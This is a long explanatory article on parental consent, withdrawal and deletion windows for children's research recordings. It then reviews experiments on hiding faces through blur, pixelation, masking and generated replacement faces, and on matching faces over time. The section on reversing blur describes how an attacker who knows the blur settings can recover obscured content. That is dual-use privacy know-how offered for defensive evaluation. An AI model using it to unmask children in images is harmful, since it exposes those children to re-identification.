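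Asking more often during childhood would reduce the problem. In *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research*, Fisher (2006) argues that researchers in long studies should repeat parental permission and assent as the child matures. Fisher also suggests letting participants withdraw their data from a data bank on request, and advises researchers to recruit enough families to allow for the losses. Under this proposal, the right to withdraw could end when the participant comes of age, or when the study is complete and the data anonymised. For a recording that stays identifiable, 18 seems too early to end this right, since that is when many people can first decide without a parent.

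### What a family agrees to in Databrary's release

Many laboratories that film children use or adapt Databrary's *Data Sharing Release* (2020), a template for asking families whether other researchers may have the recording. A parent can join the study but refuse to share the recording, with no effect on payment. In Databrary's procedure, the researcher asks at the end of the visit, when the parent knows what the camera has recorded. Wang and colleagues also split consent into two parts for MindTS-MMD, their dataset on children with Tourette syndrome.

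The form has two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether approved researchers may have the data for non-commercial research and teaching. The second is whether they may also show selected excerpts and images in public settings. Agreeing to the second could put a child's images online, because the form warns that organisers may record a talk where the material is shown and post it on a site such as YouTube. A parent who agrees is also trusting researchers they don't know to choose suitable excerpts and audiences.

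Researchers read a separate script to children who can answer for themselves. It includes the line "even if your parents say 'yes' you can still say 'no'", and only a definite yes counts as agreement. The parent must agree as well, so either the parent or the child can stop the sharing. The researcher also assures the child that friends, teachers and classmates will not see the recording unless the child allows it.

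Unlike the parent's form, the script does not tell the child that the library keeps recordings indefinitely, that a clip could end up online, or that a family can revoke permission later but "information previously shared cannot be retrieved". An eight-year-old could understand a sentence such as "If you change your mind, we can stop new people from seeing it, but some scientists may already have a copy."

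Parents also read that the camera may have picked up names and parts of their home, and that someone might identify them "unintentionally". The form's only mention of deliberate identification is that approved researchers have agreed not to reveal identities. It describes the benefit as faster progress in research on human development and behaviour and does not mention training AI models, although researchers have since trained models on Databrary videos. Non-commercial training probably falls within "research", but a parent who signed in 2020 may not have imagined it.

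### Who can open the library

Databrary gives access only after a researcher's institution signs its access agreement. Researchers qualify if their institution has an ethics board and allows them to lead their own projects, and they can share access with staff and students they supervise. They promise to keep the data confidential, avoid commercial use and treat the recordings as carefully as their own. This agreement is a stronger safeguard than the licence on a public download such as KidsArtBench, because the institution has approved each lead researcher and can discipline people who break the terms.

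Databrary's agreement with researchers covers its whole library. Databrary's *Specifics* contrasts this with ordinary data agreements, which let named people use one dataset for one purpose. A Databrary researcher can open every shared dataset and use it for many purposes, and Databrary does not itself require ethics approval for teaching. It reports more than 500 member institutions on one page and more than 780 on another. A parent who agrees to share a child's video with "authorized researchers" is therefore letting a large group of people download it.

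Every new file in Databrary is private until the laboratory changes the setting, and the laboratory may share the file only as far as the family allowed. Databrary's *Background* describes protecting participants as a duty that the library shares with researchers and their institutions. However, the researcher or institution must answer a family's request for deletion, because Databrary does not usually hold the information that links a name to a file.

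It is also unclear what deletion means on Databrary. Databrary refers to modifying and deleting personal data on request, but it also states in a passage on file versions that files, "once uploaded, are never deleted". If that is literally true, revoking permission hides a video from users but leaves it on the server and backup tapes. A European laboratory that promised erasure would need to settle this with Databrary before uploading. Databrary also advises laboratories to remove promises to destroy recordings from their consent forms, since it intends to keep data indefinitely.

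### How long families have to delete a recording

Some projects give parents time to remove footage before anyone outside the team sees it. BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras worn on the heads of children aged about six months to three years, has the most generous window for home video. Parents can mark a video for deletion while recording and retract any portion of it for six months afterwards, and the team does not share the recording until that period ends. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, report 868 hours from 31 families. The project's *Dataset* page lists 1,428 hours as of the second release.

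Researchers at Indiana University also used head cameras to study what 14 infants saw at mealtimes (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025, *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*). They asked parents to record six to eight hours of daily life. When each family finished, a researcher visited the home, reviewed video with the parent and deleted whatever the parent wanted removed.

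The Indiana review is probably easier for parents. BabyView families have recorded 28 hours on average, and few parents will rewatch it all, so in practice they have to remember what might be embarrassing. But a parent sitting next to a researcher may be reluctant to ask for much, and BabyView families have more time to realize that they object.

Bovo, Loukas and Davis (2026) gave participants a much shorter window, 14 days, to request deletion. For *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance*, they photographed the backs of people's hands with a virtual-reality headset to test whether software could tell minors from adults. Of the 436 participants, 200 were aged 10 to 17, and each of them gave assent after a guardian consented. The team gave every participant a random code, let them choose a PIN, and kept a secure table matching the two. After the 14 days,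 the team destroyed the link between them, so it could no longer look up whose pictures were whose.

Destroying the link protects children if the files leak, but it also ends their ability to withdraw. KidsArtBench's untraceable IDs have the same effect. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a team that can show it cannot identify someone in its data does not have to carry out that person's erasure request unless they supply information that makes identification possible. The hand pictures may still be personal data, since researchers have used hand images to recognise individuals. The team that holds them limits this risk by not sharing them.

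Hill and colleagues, in Montreal, keep a list linking names to codes on an encrypted drive, so a family can withdraw at any time. Their paper gives two accounts of what happens after a withdrawal. In one passage, the team anonymises the record by permanently removing the keys, and in another it destroys the clinical data and sends a confirmation letter. The difference matters to families because an anonymised record still exists. In both accounts, results the team has already obtained stay in use.

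| Project | Whose data | Chance to delete | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | Children aged about 6 months to 3 years | While recording, then any portion for six months | Recordings go to approved researchers |
| Indiana head cameras | Infants, 14 in the mealtime study | Review with a researcher when recording ends | Masked videos, and videos without identifiable faces, are due to go to Databrary |
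| Hand images | 200 minors aged 10 to 17, and 236 adults | 14 days | Team cannot trace a child's pictures and does not share them |
| COCOE registry | Patients aged 0 to 17, no images | Any time | Clinical data destroyed or anonymised, results kept |

### One family over ten years

Suppose Ella Marsh, the girl in the invented classroom photograph, is now eight, and a university laboratory in a GDPR country films her and her four-year-old brother Tom at home for an hour as they build a marble run. Their mother signs the study form, which relies on consent as the legal ground, and Ella agrees to take part. At the end, the researcher goes through the sharing release with them. Their mother would allow everything, but Ella does not want strangers to watch clips of her. The researcher ticks yes for sharing with approved researchers and no for showing excerpts.

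That evening, the only copies of the images are on the camera and the researcher's laptop. If the family withdrew consent then, the laboratory could delete everything, including its notes.

Three months later, Ella's mother remembers taking a phone call about her divorce while the camera was running. The laboratory has made a backup and a transcript but has shared nothing. It can cut those minutes from the video, delete the same passage from the transcript and replace the backup. BabyView's six-month window allows for requests like this.

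A year after the visit, the laboratory shares the video through Databrary, and over the next few years a dozen researchers download it. One trains a model on it and publishes the results. If the family then revokes its permission, the laboratory can close the file to new users and delete its own copy. The GDPR also requires the laboratory to tell recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Some will delete their copies when asked, but Databrary cannot guarantee that every copy can be recovered. Deleting the video would not remove what the model learned from it.

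In the sixth year, the researcher who led the study retires. The mother's copy of the form still lists that researcher's email address. The university can appoint someone else to look after the data. If it does not, Databrary's staff take over, but they will not change who can see a dataset without written instructions from the university.

Ella writes to the university when she is 18 and no longer needs her mother's agreement. If the laboratory kept its list of names and codes, the university can find the video in minutes. If not, Ella will have to describe the marble run and give the date of the visit, and someone will have to search. The university can then close the file, and it can delete its own copies and the entry in the list unless it claims the research exception. Databrary shares a recording only if everyone in it has agreed, so Ella's request closes the whole video and Tom does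 not have to do anything.

The published results, the trained model and any copies that nobody can trace will remain. But no clip of Ella is on a conference's YouTube channel, because she refused to allow excerpts when she was eight.

### People who never signed

When an infant wears a head camera, the infant is the research participant, but the footage shows the faces of parents, siblings, visitors and perhaps a friend's baby. A mother can give permission for her own children but not for the friend's baby.

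Ramirez and colleagues concluded that sharing their raw videos would be unethical because the images include the faces of people who never consented and details that could identify particular families. Their protocol does not allow it, and they plan to give Databrary a version with faces masked, along with the raw videos that show no identifiable face. A neighbour might still recognise the kitchen in these videos or, if there is sound, a visitor's voice.

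Databrary requires permission from everyone who appears in a recording, including the research staff. This works better when a researcher is in the room and can see who comes in than when a family records alone for weeks. Long and colleagues let parents choose when to record so that they can avoid privacy problems. This relies on parents to consider their guests' privacy too, because a guest who doesn't know about the recording can't ask anyone to delete it.

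Ethics boards may overlook the risk to a child's relatives if they decide that the relatives are not participants. Fisher discusses studies in which children answer questions about their parents' smoking, work or hygiene. The US rules protect relatives only if the researchers deal with them directly or record private information that identifies them. Fisher wants researchers to decide early whether relatives need the protections of participants and, if so, to seek their consent or change what they collect. The decision should be easy for video, because a clear face and voice identify a relative just as they identify the child.

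### How many families agree

Most parents who let researchers film at home will also share the recording with other scientists. For *A transdisciplinary process-oriented approach to evaluate infant exposure to indoor dust*, Boor, Adolph and colleagues (2026) filmed infants aged 3 to 24 months for an hour each to see how often they put things in their mouths. After 176 sessions in New York City and around West Lafayette, Indiana, the researchers offered caregivers Databrary's sharing levels.

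| Site | Agreed to share with approved researchers | Also allowed public excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 98% | 75% |
| West Lafayette | 100% | 24% |

The high figures in the middle column come from people who had already let a stranger with a camera into their home. Parents who dislike being filmed would have turned down the visit, so they are not counted in the percentages. The team recruited through social media, community events and hospital birth wards and paid each family $100. It excluded infants who had known disabilities, were born early or had caregivers who could not answer questions in English. The Indiana families were mostly white.

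The difference in the last column is more informative, because both sites followed the same protocol. Boor and colleagues do not explain it. Parents in a smaller community may worry more that someone they know will see the clip. Staff may also have asked the question differently, and the New York researchers work at the university where Databrary is based. A laboratory should not assume that parents who accept controlled access also accept public clips. Combining the two questions would either lose families who would have shared with scientists or pressure them to accept more exposure than they want.

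Parents are more cautious in surveys. In *A survey on the attitudes of parents with young children*, Fish and Jones (2021) surveyed UK caregivers online about monitoring infants at home. They emailed 1,061 volunteers registered with Birkbeck's BabyLab, a London infant research centre, and posted the link on social media. They analysed answers from 410 people, and 333 of them finished all 61 questions. For data that identified the child, such as video, 151 of 327 respondents would share only with the BabyLab, and 127 would share with researchers anywhere in the world. About 43% of caregivers were willing to share more widely if the team could anonymise the data.

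British parents were therefore much more divided than American parents over who may see a recording. The surveyed parents were imagining a study, with no particular library or access agreement in front of them, which is different from saying yes to a friendly researcher who has just spent an hour with the baby. It is hard to know which answer better reflects what parents want, but it would be a mistake to treat 98% as the share of all parents who are comfortable with sharing.

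Fish and Jones also found that 80.7% of caregivers wanted to be able to censor video and 75.5% wanted to be able to censor sound, which is good support for deletion windows like BabyView's. Hiding identities automatically had a smaller effect on willingness to take part. Just over half of the caregivers gave the same answer whether software removed identifying details at the point of recording or staff processed the original by hand. About 85% of the rest preferred the software.

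These samples consist largely of educated and often wealthy families. Of the 410 people in the British survey, 393 were mothers, and about 89% of the children's mothers had been to college or university. More than a quarter of the households earned at least £100,000 a year. In BabyView, 24 of the 31 families had a parent with a graduate degree, and seven were families of child development researchers. The average income was about $232,000 among the 27 families that reported one, and none of the children was Black. People who know how research works may find it easier to trust a university, and they are also more likely to know that they can ask a laboratory to delete their child's data. Families with less money, less English or worse experience of institutions might answer differently. Hill and colleagues plan to record the age band, diagnosis and home region of patients who decline to join,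 which would let them measure some of the differences between those who join and those who don't.

The surveys and uptake figures also reflect only what adults decided. The children in the home-video studies were too young to ask, and the British survey went to caregivers. Bovo and colleagues did ask 200 children, but they describe only those who took part, so the number who refused is unknown. Laboratories that use Databrary's template with older children may not know how many children refused either, because the child and parent share one set of yes and no boxes, and a "no" does not show which of them refused.

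## Experiments on hiding faces

A family that withdraws its permission can't recall the copies that other researchers already hold, so some teams alter faces before sharing any data, as the Indiana head-camera team plans to do. The two main techniques are obfuscation, which blurs, pixelates or masks part of an image, and face replacement, which swaps the real face for a computer-generated one.

To test methods of hiding faces, researchers alter pictures whose subjects they already know and count how often software or human viewers can still identify those subjects. Blur does worse in these tests than its popularity suggests. Almost all the results come from pictures of adults or pictures without people.

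### Four ways to cover a face

Software finds the face, marks out a region around it, and changes the pixels inside. In *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) write four methods in the same form. X is the picture, and M is a grid of the same size with a 1 for every pixel of the face and a 0 everywhere else. ⊙ means multiplying two grids pixel by pixel, so X ⊙ (1 − M) is the picture with the face pixels set to zero, and each method fills in those pixels differently.

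- Masking: X ⊙ (1 − M) + 0 ⊙ M. The software paints the region black.
- Gaussian blur: X ⊙ (1 − M) + (X ∗ G) ⊙ M. G is a small table of weights, largest in the middle and fading outwards. X ∗ G is the picture after the software has replaced each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A wider table smooths more.
- Pixelation: X ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. The software divides the region into blocks, and A gives every pixel the average colour of its block. A face after 4 by 4 pixelation consists of 16 coloured squares, and after 1 by 1 pixelation it is one flat colour.
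- Pixelation with added noise: X ⊙ (1 − M) + (A + N) ⊙ M. N shifts each block's colour by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Blur is the usual choice because it looks the least jarring. Google used it for faces and licence plates in Street View.

### Why blur keeps the information

Suppose a picture is a ring of four pixels with brightness 10, 30, 50 and 90, so the last pixel is next to the first. A blur replaces each pixel's value with 0.6 of that value plus 0.2 of each neighbour's. The first pixel becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 30, and the whole ring becomes 30, 30, 54 and 66.

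The blurred values are closer together, and the first two are now identical. But anyone who knows the weights can recover the original values by solving four equations with four unknowns, whose only solution is 10, 30, 50 and 90. For example, the first and third pixels have the same two neighbours, which add 24 to both blurred values. Dividing the difference between those blurred values, 54 − 30 = 24, by the weight of 0.6 therefore gives the original difference, 40.

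Pixelating the ring as one block replaces all four values with their average, 45. The originals could have been 10, 30, 50 and 90, or 0, 0, 90 and 90, or many other sets with the same average. Software can't determine which set is right without other information about the picture.

Unlike the ring, real blurring software often blurs several times and rounds the results, which destroys a little information each time. Mahloujifar and colleagues analyzed exact blurring mathematically and tested rounded blurring in experiments.

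### What the mathematics guarantees

Mahloujifar and colleagues treat each person as a probability distribution over all the pictures a camera might take of that face from different angles and in different light. Two people are hard to tell apart if their distributions overlap a lot, as they might for two sisters. They measure this separation with the Rényi divergence, D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. They state four propositions about what happens to D for any two people.

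- After an exact blur, D is the same as before. Every original has its own blurred version, as in the ring, so the two people are exactly as distinguishable as they were.
- After masking, D is 0, because everyone's face becomes the same black patch.
- After pixelation, D is the same or smaller.
- After pixelation with added noise, D is at most α × W² ÷ σ². W measures how far apart the two people's pictures are, and α is a setting of the divergence. Doubling the noise cuts this limit to a quarter.

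The protection in the third proposition depends on the faces, because an all-black picture and an all-white one are just as easy to tell apart after pixelation. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a guarantee for pixelation that holds for every dataset. Their analysis also assumes that the method hides the whole picture, so it does not cover what a viewer could learn from the background.

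### Reversing a blur

An attacker can try to reverse a blur by searching for an unblurred picture that the same blur would turn into the published one. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume a worst case, in which the attacker knows the exact software, its settings and the outline of the blurred region. They consider this fairly realistic because some teams publish their blurring code along with the data. Documenting the method well may therefore make a blur easier to undo. Masking doesn't have this problem, because knowing how someone painted a box black does not help recover what is under it.

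Mahloujifar and colleagues thought that measuring recognition of real people would raise ethical concerns, so they used pictures of licence plates, house numbers from Street View and handwritten digits. They altered each picture, tried to reverse the alteration, and counted how many characters ordinary text-recognition software got right before and after. The table gives the percentages. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which they trained new text-recognition software on altered pictures labelled with the correct answers.

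| Alteration | Plates, as published | Plates, after reversal | House numbers, as published | House numbers, after reversal | House numbers, specially trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 35 | 88 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 84 |
| Heavier blur | 26 | 60 | 29.6 | 55.4 | 72 |
| 4 by 4 pixelation | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 55.1 |
| 4 by 4 pixelation with noise | 24.5 | 24.5 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 49.2 |
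| 1 by 1 pixelation | 22 | 22 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

Reversing the light blur raised the share of licence plate characters that the software could read from 35% to 88%. Trying to reverse 4 by 4 pixelation made no difference, and the share stayed at 24.6%. That figure overstates how much of the text survived, because the software scored 22% on plates that were a single flat colour. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that the software had learned the fixed layout of European plates and could guess some characters.

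The light blur on the house numbers had the same setting that an earlier team used to blur people's faces in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for training object recognition. Heavier blur gave more protection, but reversing it still nearly doubled the share of house numbers that the software could read.

Pixelation did worse in the last column. A reader that had trained on 4 by 4 pixelated house numbers got 55.1% right, and 83.5% on clean handwritten digits. This is consistent with the ring example, because the reader learned what each of the ten digits tends to look like after pixelation and picked the closest, without recovering the lost detail. Adding noise barely changed the result on handwritten digits (80.9%), perhaps because the team added so little.

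None of these numbers is a recognition rate for faces. Mahloujifar and colleagues show some reversed face blurs as illustrations, but they did not measure whether anyone could recognise the people. A stranger looking for one child among millions has a much harder task than software choosing among ten digits, but a classmate choosing among 25 children does not. The results on handwritten digits are therefore a useful warning about pixelated class photographs, although faces vary far more than neat digits do.

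Masking is the safest way to hide the pixels it covers, and pixelating a face into one or a few blocks is nearly as safe. A light blur is a poor choice for a dataset that people may keep for decades.

### What hiding faces costs a model

Mahloujifar and colleagues trained the same model on several versions of ImageNet and measured how often its top prediction was correct. They found little sign that covering faces with black boxes makes images less useful for training, the concern that often leads teams to choose blur.

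| Faces in the training pictures | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.85% |
| 1 by 1 pixelation | 75.36% |
| 4 by 4 pixelation with noise | 75.33% |
| Masking | 75.09% |
| Blur | 74.98% |

Every method of hiding faces lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe blur as the most useful method overall, but it lowered accuracy the most on ImageNet. They also trained a larger model on 2.1 billion captioned pictures, and hiding faces lowered its ImageNet accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

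Hiding faces reduced performance more for software that maps the position of a person's body. On one measure, the software scored 63.5 with unaltered pictures, 61.7 with blurring, 61.2 with pixelation and 61.0 with masking.

Recognising buses or dogs barely requires seeing faces, so a team training software for these tasks has little reason to leave children's faces visible. But a team studying where toddlers look or when they smile would lose what it wanted to measure if faces were hidden.

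### What people recognise around a black box

Doctors who publish photographs of patients have long put a black bar across the eyes. Preston, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Informed Consent In Facial Photograph Publishing*, tested this kind of masking by showing pictures of 20 celebrities to 16 university students and staff over video calls. Each celebrity appeared in eight stages, starting with a box over the eyes, forehead, nose, cheeks and mouth and ending with the whole face visible. The participants spoke up as soon as they recognised someone.

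Viewers recognised 55.5% of the faces when only the hair and neck were showing. The cumulative figure rose to 84.8% once the mouth was visible, 94.8% with the nose as well, and 95.5% when a bar covered only the eyes and eyebrows, a method some guidelines accept. These percentages exclude 30 of the 320 viewings, in which the participant did not know the celebrity even from the full face. With those included, viewers recognised about half of the faces from the hair and neck alone.

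This is consistent with the proposition that masking leaves nothing to tell people apart, because it applies only to the pixels under the box. A mask has to cover the hair as well as the facial features to hide a child from people who know them.

Preston and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, the "letterbox", which crops away everything except a strip of the face. Viewers recognised 2% of the celebrities from two small boxes around the eyes, 31.6% from the whole area around the eyes, and 52.4% when the strip included the eyebrows. A second group of 16 people saw only half of each strip. None recognised anyone from a single eye, but 40.9% of the faces were recognisable when the strip included the forehead. Preston and colleagues suggest the half strip for conditions that affect one eye, so a doctor could publish a photo of a child's drooping eyelid without showing the rest of the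 face.

The participants knew that every face belonged to a celebrity and could guess more than once, which gave them an advantage over a typical reader of a medical journal. Preston and colleagues argue that their position resembles that of friends and relatives, who already have someone in mind when they see a picture of a person with the same condition. The figures are therefore a better guide to how well a classmate or an aunt could identify a child than to how well a stranger could. An aunt has probably also seen the child far more often than the participants had seen the celebrities.

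Some journals have accepted a bar over a patient's eyes in place of the patient's consent. Preston and colleagues recommend instead that consent forms state which method will be used and how well it works, or that its effectiveness is unknown. A child's form might read "we will cover your face, but people who know you may still recognise you".

### Replacing the face

Face replacement tries to keep the picture natural and useful while changing who appears in it. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveyed 112 methods of hiding identity, going back to the 1990s. One early approach, k-Same, sorts faces into groups of k and replaces each face with its group's average. Face-matching software can then pick the right person at most 1/k of the time, or 10% for groups of ten. But this guarantee holds only against someone who has no other information, and averaged faces often look unnatural.

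Newer methods replace the original face with a generated one. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) describes a method that builds on an earlier system called DeepPrivacy. The software first marks 68 points on the original face, such as the corners of the mouth and points along the eyebrows. A neural network trained on 70,000 portraits then fills in the head region with a new face that fits those points. Finally, the software copies the original shading onto the new face, so that light still falls from the same side, and adjusts the colour to match the original's average skin tone.

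Celona and colleagues compared their method with eight others on celebrity portraits. To compare identity, they used face-matching software to turn the original and new faces into lists of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and unrelated faces score near 0. To compare expression, they used another program to label the emotion in both pictures and counted how often the labels matched.

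| Method | Similarity to the original face (lower hides more) | Same emotion label |
|---|---|---|
| RiDDLE | 0.03 | 67.7% |
| G²Face | 0.14 | 72.0% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 0.17 | 51.2% |
| DeepPrivacy | 0.19 | 53.3% |
| Celona and colleagues | 0.21 | 75.0% |
| FALCO | 0.48 | 59.4% |

Every method changed the apparent emotion in at least a quarter of the pictures, and the worst did so in almost half. A method that hides identity better does not always lose more expression. RiDDLE hid identity best and still kept expression better than both versions of DeepPrivacy, though its pictures were less realistic than those of most other methods.

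### How many methods hide anyone

Similarity scores do not directly measure how often matching software would still find the person. Wei, Yu and colleagues measured this in *How Private is Private?* (October 2026). The Finnish group, which includes all three people who wrote the survey, built a test set of 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people, balanced by gender and ethnicity, and ran 12 methods on it. Seven of the methods use generative software to create new faces or alter parts of existing ones. The other five make small changes to the pixels that mislead matching software but leave the face looking much the same.

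To count successes, the researchers set the matchers to a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, meaning that a matcher wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people. Three methods each stopped the matchers from linking 93% to 96% of faces to the originals. Seven methods protected at most 27% of faces, and three of those protected fewer than 1%. The other two protected none.

Wei and colleagues also scored what each method preserved by running the same analysis software on the original and altered faces and rating how well the two results agreed, from 0 to 1. This way, nobody had to label 99,928 pictures by hand. They checked the approach on 3,068 photographs that already had expression labels, and the agreement scores were within 0.06 of the accuracy the software actually kept on the altered faces.

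| Method | What it does | Faces that escaped a match | Expression kept | Heart signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIAGAN | Replaces the face | 93–96% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| TI-DIM | Makes small pixel changes | 93–96% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| TIP-IM | Makes small pixel changes | 93–96% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| G²Face | Generates a new face, reversibly | At most 27% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| DeID-rPPG | Alters the face but keeps the heart signal | None | 0.96 | 0.91 |
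| Adv-Makeup | Adds artificial eye make-up | None | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Two of the three methods that defeated the face matchers make only small pixel changes, so a classmate would still recognise the child immediately. CIAGAN, the only one that gives the child a different face, did the most damage to everything else, scoring 0.08 for keeping the eyes, nose and mouth in their original positions.

Methods that rely on small pixel changes have another weakness when data stay in circulation. Wei and colleagues report in their survey that such changes often fail against matchers they were not designed for, and that resizing or compressing the file can weaken them. A matcher built ten years from now might not be affected by them at all.

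G²Face was one of the best methods in Celona and colleagues' test but protected at most 27% of faces in the Finnish team's test. The two tests used different pictures and different face matchers. Celona and colleagues used an older matcher, FaceNet, while the Finnish team combined three newer ones. The Finnish team concludes that many earlier claims of privacy reflect tests against a single, often outdated matcher.

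Wei and colleagues rank the methods by combining five scores: hiding identity, image quality, visible traits such as age and expression, subtle signals such as gaze, and the heart signal. They use the harmonic mean, which with equal weights is 5 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d + 1/e). A very low score on any one measure pulls this mean down sharply. Adv-Makeup scored 0.012 for hiding identity but did well on nearly everything else. An ordinary average would give it 0.67, ahead of TIP-IM at 0.65, even though TIP-IM defeats the face-matching systems. The harmonic mean gives Adv-Makeup 0.06 and TIP-IM 0.61.

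TIP-IM's 0.61 was the best result of the twelve. The scores do not measure how well people could recognise the faces, and the group's survey found that only about 15% of methods include any test with human viewers. This omission matters more than the ranking for children's pictures, because the people most likely to recognise a child are those who already know the child.

### Reversible replacement

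Some methods let an authorised person restore the original face. The software uses a password or key to generate a new face, and the correct key reverses the change. A wrong key should produce some other face. Hospitals might want to restore faces for audits, and courts for evidence.

Hiding a face reversibly is closer to pseudonymisation than to anonymisation, because someone keeps the means of undoing it. In their survey, Wei and colleagues warn that most of these systems learn from examples how to recover the face instead of protecting it with proper cryptography. An attacker could therefore guess or steal a key, or use other information about the person. Wei and colleagues suggest combining face generators with established encryption methods as a direction for research.

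A hospital can keep both the key and the altered pictures on its own servers. Publishing the pictures is riskier, because if the key leaked years later, anyone who had downloaded them could restore the faces, and the hospital could not secure those copies with a new key. A team that may need the originals again can store them separately under controlled access and publish irreversibly altered copies.

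### What a new face loses

A replacement face may look convincing and still be useless for the research, so a researcher cannot check it just by looking. In the Finnish comparison, visible traits such as age usually survived, but the tiny changes in skin colour that software uses to estimate heart rate from video often did not. Nine of the twelve methods scored 0.8 or better for preserving visible traits, but only two of those nine also preserved the heart signal. Four of the seven generative methods scored below 0.33 for preserving that signal.

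Clinical signs are even harder to preserve. A doctor may diagnose a genetic syndrome partly from the spacing of a child's eyes or the shape of the upper lip. A generator that replaces the face could remove those features or, worse, add ones the child does not have. Wei and colleagues' survey lists a few methods for specific medical uses, including one that keeps facial movement in patients with Parkinson's disease. It describes stroke, tremor and the unusual expressions associated with autism as unsolved cases in which doctors need to check the results.

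A team that studies such signs in children would do better to share the real pictures under controlled access, with the family's permission, or to release only derived features. Replacing faces suits pictures where the face is incidental, such as a bystander in a playground scene.

Details that face replacement leaves unchanged can also help identify the child. Celona and colleagues deliberately preserve skin tone, pose, lighting and expression, and do not alter the background. Anyone who has the original photograph, perhaps from a school website, could match the two pictures without looking at the face.

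### Tests on children

None of these experiments reports a result for children. Mahloujifar and colleagues measured digits and plates, Preston and colleagues used well-known celebrities, and Celona and colleagues also tested on celebrity portraits. The Finnish comparison reports small differences by gender and ethnicity but does not report differences by age.

Wei and colleagues' survey attributes this partly to the standard test collections, which consist mainly of well-lit, nearly frontal web photographs of adults. They say that results on these collections overstate how well the methods would work for children. They consider FG-NET, ITWCC and CLF, which Won and colleagues also listed, too small and too uniform.

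Researchers have good privacy reasons not to collect more images of children's faces, but the shortage leaves the tools for hiding those faces untested. One partial solution would be to run the experiments inside an existing restricted library such as Databrary. Researchers could hide faces in recordings that families have already agreed to share, measure how often a face matcher or an approved viewer still recognised the child, and publish only the percentages. They would need to test the unaltered pictures first, because if a matcher often fails on young children anyway, a low score after blurring is little evidence that the blur works.

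The measures of what survives face replacement may also fail on children. In October 2026, an audit found that expression models trained on adults misread children. This undermines the agreement scores, which are high when a program gives the same answer for both faces, even if both answers are wrong. If a program mistakes a four-year-old's concentration for anger in both the original and the replacement face, the method gets a perfect score for preserving the expression. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the software carries over to their scores. Their check against human labels cannot rule out this problem in children because they did not report results for children separately.

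The generators might make similar mistakes. One trained on few pictures of toddlers could give a two-year-old the features of an older child, which would spoil a study of age. A team could check for this by having people who work with young children estimate ages from a sample of altered pictures.

### Faces that the software misses

All these methods work only on faces that the software has found. Mahloujifar and colleagues state that they assume a good detector. Wei and colleagues discarded every photograph in which the software found no face, or more than one, before their comparison. Their success rates therefore apply only to detected faces and do not account for the chance that the software misses one.

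Even a low miss rate can leave faces visible in many group photographs. If software detected 99% of the faces in 1,000 class photographs of 25 children each, it would miss about 250. If the misses fell at random, about 220 of the photographs would show at least one child whose face was not hidden.

Missed faces are a bigger problem in video, because one clear frame is enough to identify someone. The software that Wang and colleagues used for MindTS-MMD found no face in 2.4% of frames. That is a good result for a seated child in front of a camera, but at 25 frames a second it would come to 36 frames a minute. The child may have turned away in some of those frames, but others may show a profile or a face half behind a hand. Footage from an infant's head camera is likely to be harder for the software, since it shows parents from below, very close, and often cut off by the edge of the picture.

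Teams can miss fewer faces by masking the same area in the frames just before and after a detected face, and by lowering the detector's threshold, which also masks some things that only resemble faces. Masking a few objects by mistake, such as door handles, does little harm to most research. People should then check a random sample, as they would for names on drawings. Audits of scraped collections have also found faces that automatic blurring missed.

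Some cameras avoid this problem by never recording a clear face. Wei and colleagues' survey describes systems that film at about 16 by 12 pixels, so a face covers only about four pixels, but software can still recognise what people are doing. Others use lenses that distort the picture before the camera records it, though attackers can reverse simple out-of-focus designs much as they can reverse a digital blur. Such cameras could count how often children move around a classroom but would be useless for studying faces. They would also suit the parents in Fish and Jones's survey who preferred automatic removal at the point of recording.

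### People who are recognisable without a face

Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is blacked out but whose shirt still shows the team and number. They exclude such clues, as do most other experiments on hiding faces. Preston and colleagues even replaced the background of every photograph with plain black. Their viewers could use only hair and a neck as clues, whereas a real school photograph would also show clothes, friends and a classroom.

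Wei and colleagues' survey lists body shape, walk, voice, gaze and hand movements as features that can each identify a person without the face. It also describes a 2006 study of people who worked from home on camera. A blur light enough to show colleagues what someone was doing did not hide who it was, because the person's movements and surroundings identified them. Home video of children poses the same problem, since researchers usually want to see what the child is doing.

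According to the survey, hiding the face alone is still worthwhile. Commercial face-search services need a face, recognising someone by their walk requires video, and matching by body shape becomes unreliable when people change clothes. Hiding faces therefore protects children best against strangers who search in bulk, and much less against people who already know them.

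## Experiments on matching children's faces over time

When a team releases a picture that shows a child's face, or blurs it in a way that someone can reverse, changes in the face as the child grows may be the only protection left against re-identification. Researchers at Clarkson University have measured this protection by photographing the same children every few months and testing whether software can still match the early pictures to the later ones.

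### How software compares two faces

A face matcher first finds the face in each picture and straightens it. A neural network then converts each face into a list of numbers, 512 of them in MagFace, the 2021 matcher that the Clarkson researchers mostly used. The network has learned from labelled photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. The software compares the two lists and calculates a similarity score. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that matchers usually work on people who were not in their training data, so the software could compare two pictures of Ella Marsh without being trained on her.

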